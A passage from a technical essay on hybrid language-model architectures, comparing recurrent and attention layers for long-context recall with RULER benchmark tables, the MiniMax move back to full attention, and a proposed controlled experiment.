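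Two layers are provably enough for joint recall, a recurrent layer followed by one with hashed attention. The recurrent layer can carry the current context forward and add it to each key, so that "a in B" and "a in A" get different vectors, and the hash can then match a query to the right one. The recurrent state needs to grow only with the logarithm of n, and total computation is on the order of n log² n. If the attention pattern is fixed in advance, like a sliding window, the right entry may lie outside it, and the recurrent state then has to grow at least in proportion to n/k.

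Hashing works poorly when many queries need the same few tokens, such as the instructions at the start of a prompt, because those tokens sit in only a few buckets. The full design, HAX, therefore adds a small network that scores each key as it arrives, and every query also attends to the k highest-scoring keys so far. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, HAX consistently beat Mamba and Mamba-2, whether or not those models were combined with fixed sparse attention patterns.

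Sparse attention reduces the number of comparisons but not the storage, because a later query may be assigned to any bucket. A hybrid that uses sparse attention therefore keeps a growing cache, like any other hybrid.

### What released models do

One layer in four has become a common choice. Qwen3.5 uses it at every size Zeng and colleagues describe, up to the 27-billion-weight version, which has 16 full-attention layers out of 64. Ornith-397B has 15 out of 60. Merrill and colleagues ran RULER on several released models, before any training to follow instructions:

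| Model | Layers with full attention | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Linear | 25% | 88.5 | 94.0 | 90.2 | 90.5 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 15% | 96.2 | 93.8 | 90.3 | 85.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 25% | 92.7 | 90.0 | 86.4 | 85.0 |
| Falcon H1 | All, each beside Mamba-2 | 92.0 | 89.7 | 83.0 | 77.2 |
| Qwen 3 (transformer) | 100% | 95.5 | 93.5 | 90.1 | Not tested |
| Falcon Mamba | None | 68.2 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

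The hybrids still recall information at lengths where Falcon Mamba, which is purely recurrent, fails completely. Falcon Mamba is about the same size as Olmo Hybrid and trained on about as many tokens (6 trillion). But it is an older design and trained on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, so its lack of attention layers isn't the only difference. Among the hybrids, the share of attention layers doesn't predict the score. Falcon H1 has attention in every layer but scores the lowest of them at 64,000 tokens.

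Olmo Hybrid has a better control, the transformer Olmo 3, which has nearly the same size, data and training. Olmo 3 uses full attention in a quarter of its layers and sliding windows of 4,096 tokens in the rest. Merrill and colleagues replaced the sliding-window layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, so both models use full attention in a quarter of their layers.

| Model | Method for extending to long texts | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 |
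|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

YaRN rescales the position information in the attention layers, and DroPE removes it. Merrill and colleagues report that their hybrid gains 14.1 points over the transformer at 64,000 tokens, but 8.1 of those points come from switching the hybrid from YaRN to DroPE, which they didn't try on the transformer. With YaRN in both models, the hybrid's gain was 6 points. This is good evidence that recurrent layers can replace sliding windows without hurting recall, but it doesn't show how far the share of full attention could be reduced.

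In *Kimi Linear*, Moonshot AI reports that its model scores 84.3 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, with a speed-up of 3.98 times. At a million tokens, the model generates text 6.3 times as fast as the version with full attention throughout. Like Olmo Hybrid, it uses no position information in its attention layers. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot has since kept this feature in the larger Kimi K3.

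### A return to full attention

By contrast, the Chinese company MiniMax released a hybrid with 400 billion weights and about seven linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer, then used full attention in every layer of its next main model, M2. In a post from October 2025, MiniMax says it is still working on efficient attention, but that such methods have "some way to go" before they definitively beat full attention in a large commercial system. It also cites the growing complexity of the whole system and the variety of uses it has to serve.

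In May 2026, VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reported a more specific reason. The more efficient methods MiniMax tried for M2 had damaged multi-hop reasoning, in which a model connects clues from different parts of a document. The company planned to use sparse attention for M3.

MiniMax's objection to judging hybrids by needle tests is reasonable. Finding a needle takes one lookup, which a few attention heads can do. Following a chain of clues takes several lookups, each depending on the last, and a model with few attention layers has fewer chances to make them in one pass. However, MiniMax doesn't report a controlled comparison, and Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, which are hybrids, also came out of large-scale development.

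### Separating attention from scale and training

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) takes the strongest position in favour of attention, arguing that linear layers are good at knowledge and very short contexts but that recall beyond a few hundred tokens needs attention. Linear layers learn such recall so much more slowly that they are unlikely to replace more than sliding windows of a few thousand tokens, even with far longer training. The Olmo comparison fits this prediction, since the recurrent layers there replaced sliding windows.

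Training can also change recall without changing the layers. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning hybrids on written-out reasoning can break their long-range recall. So a released hybrid's recall score could be low because of a late stage of training, or high because it was trained on many long texts.

A useful experiment would train hybrids from scratch at two or more model sizes, with full attention in, say, one layer, an eighth of the layers, a quarter and a half. Each hybrid would need several runs, and all of them would need the same long training texts and the same treatment of positions. A full-attention model would serve as a control. The placement of the full-attention layers should vary separately from their number, because the results from Bick and colleagues show that placement can matter as much. Besides single needles, the tests would need to include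 multi-hop questions and lists of similar needles at 100,000 tokens or more.

Repeating the runs with a training loss that rewards distant recall would show whether extra attention layers are making up for weak training. If one or two well-placed attention layers then matched the recall of a network with attention in a quarter of its layers, most of the cache in current hybrids would be unnecessary. If recall on multi-hop questions still rose with every added attention layer, MiniMax's caution would look justified.
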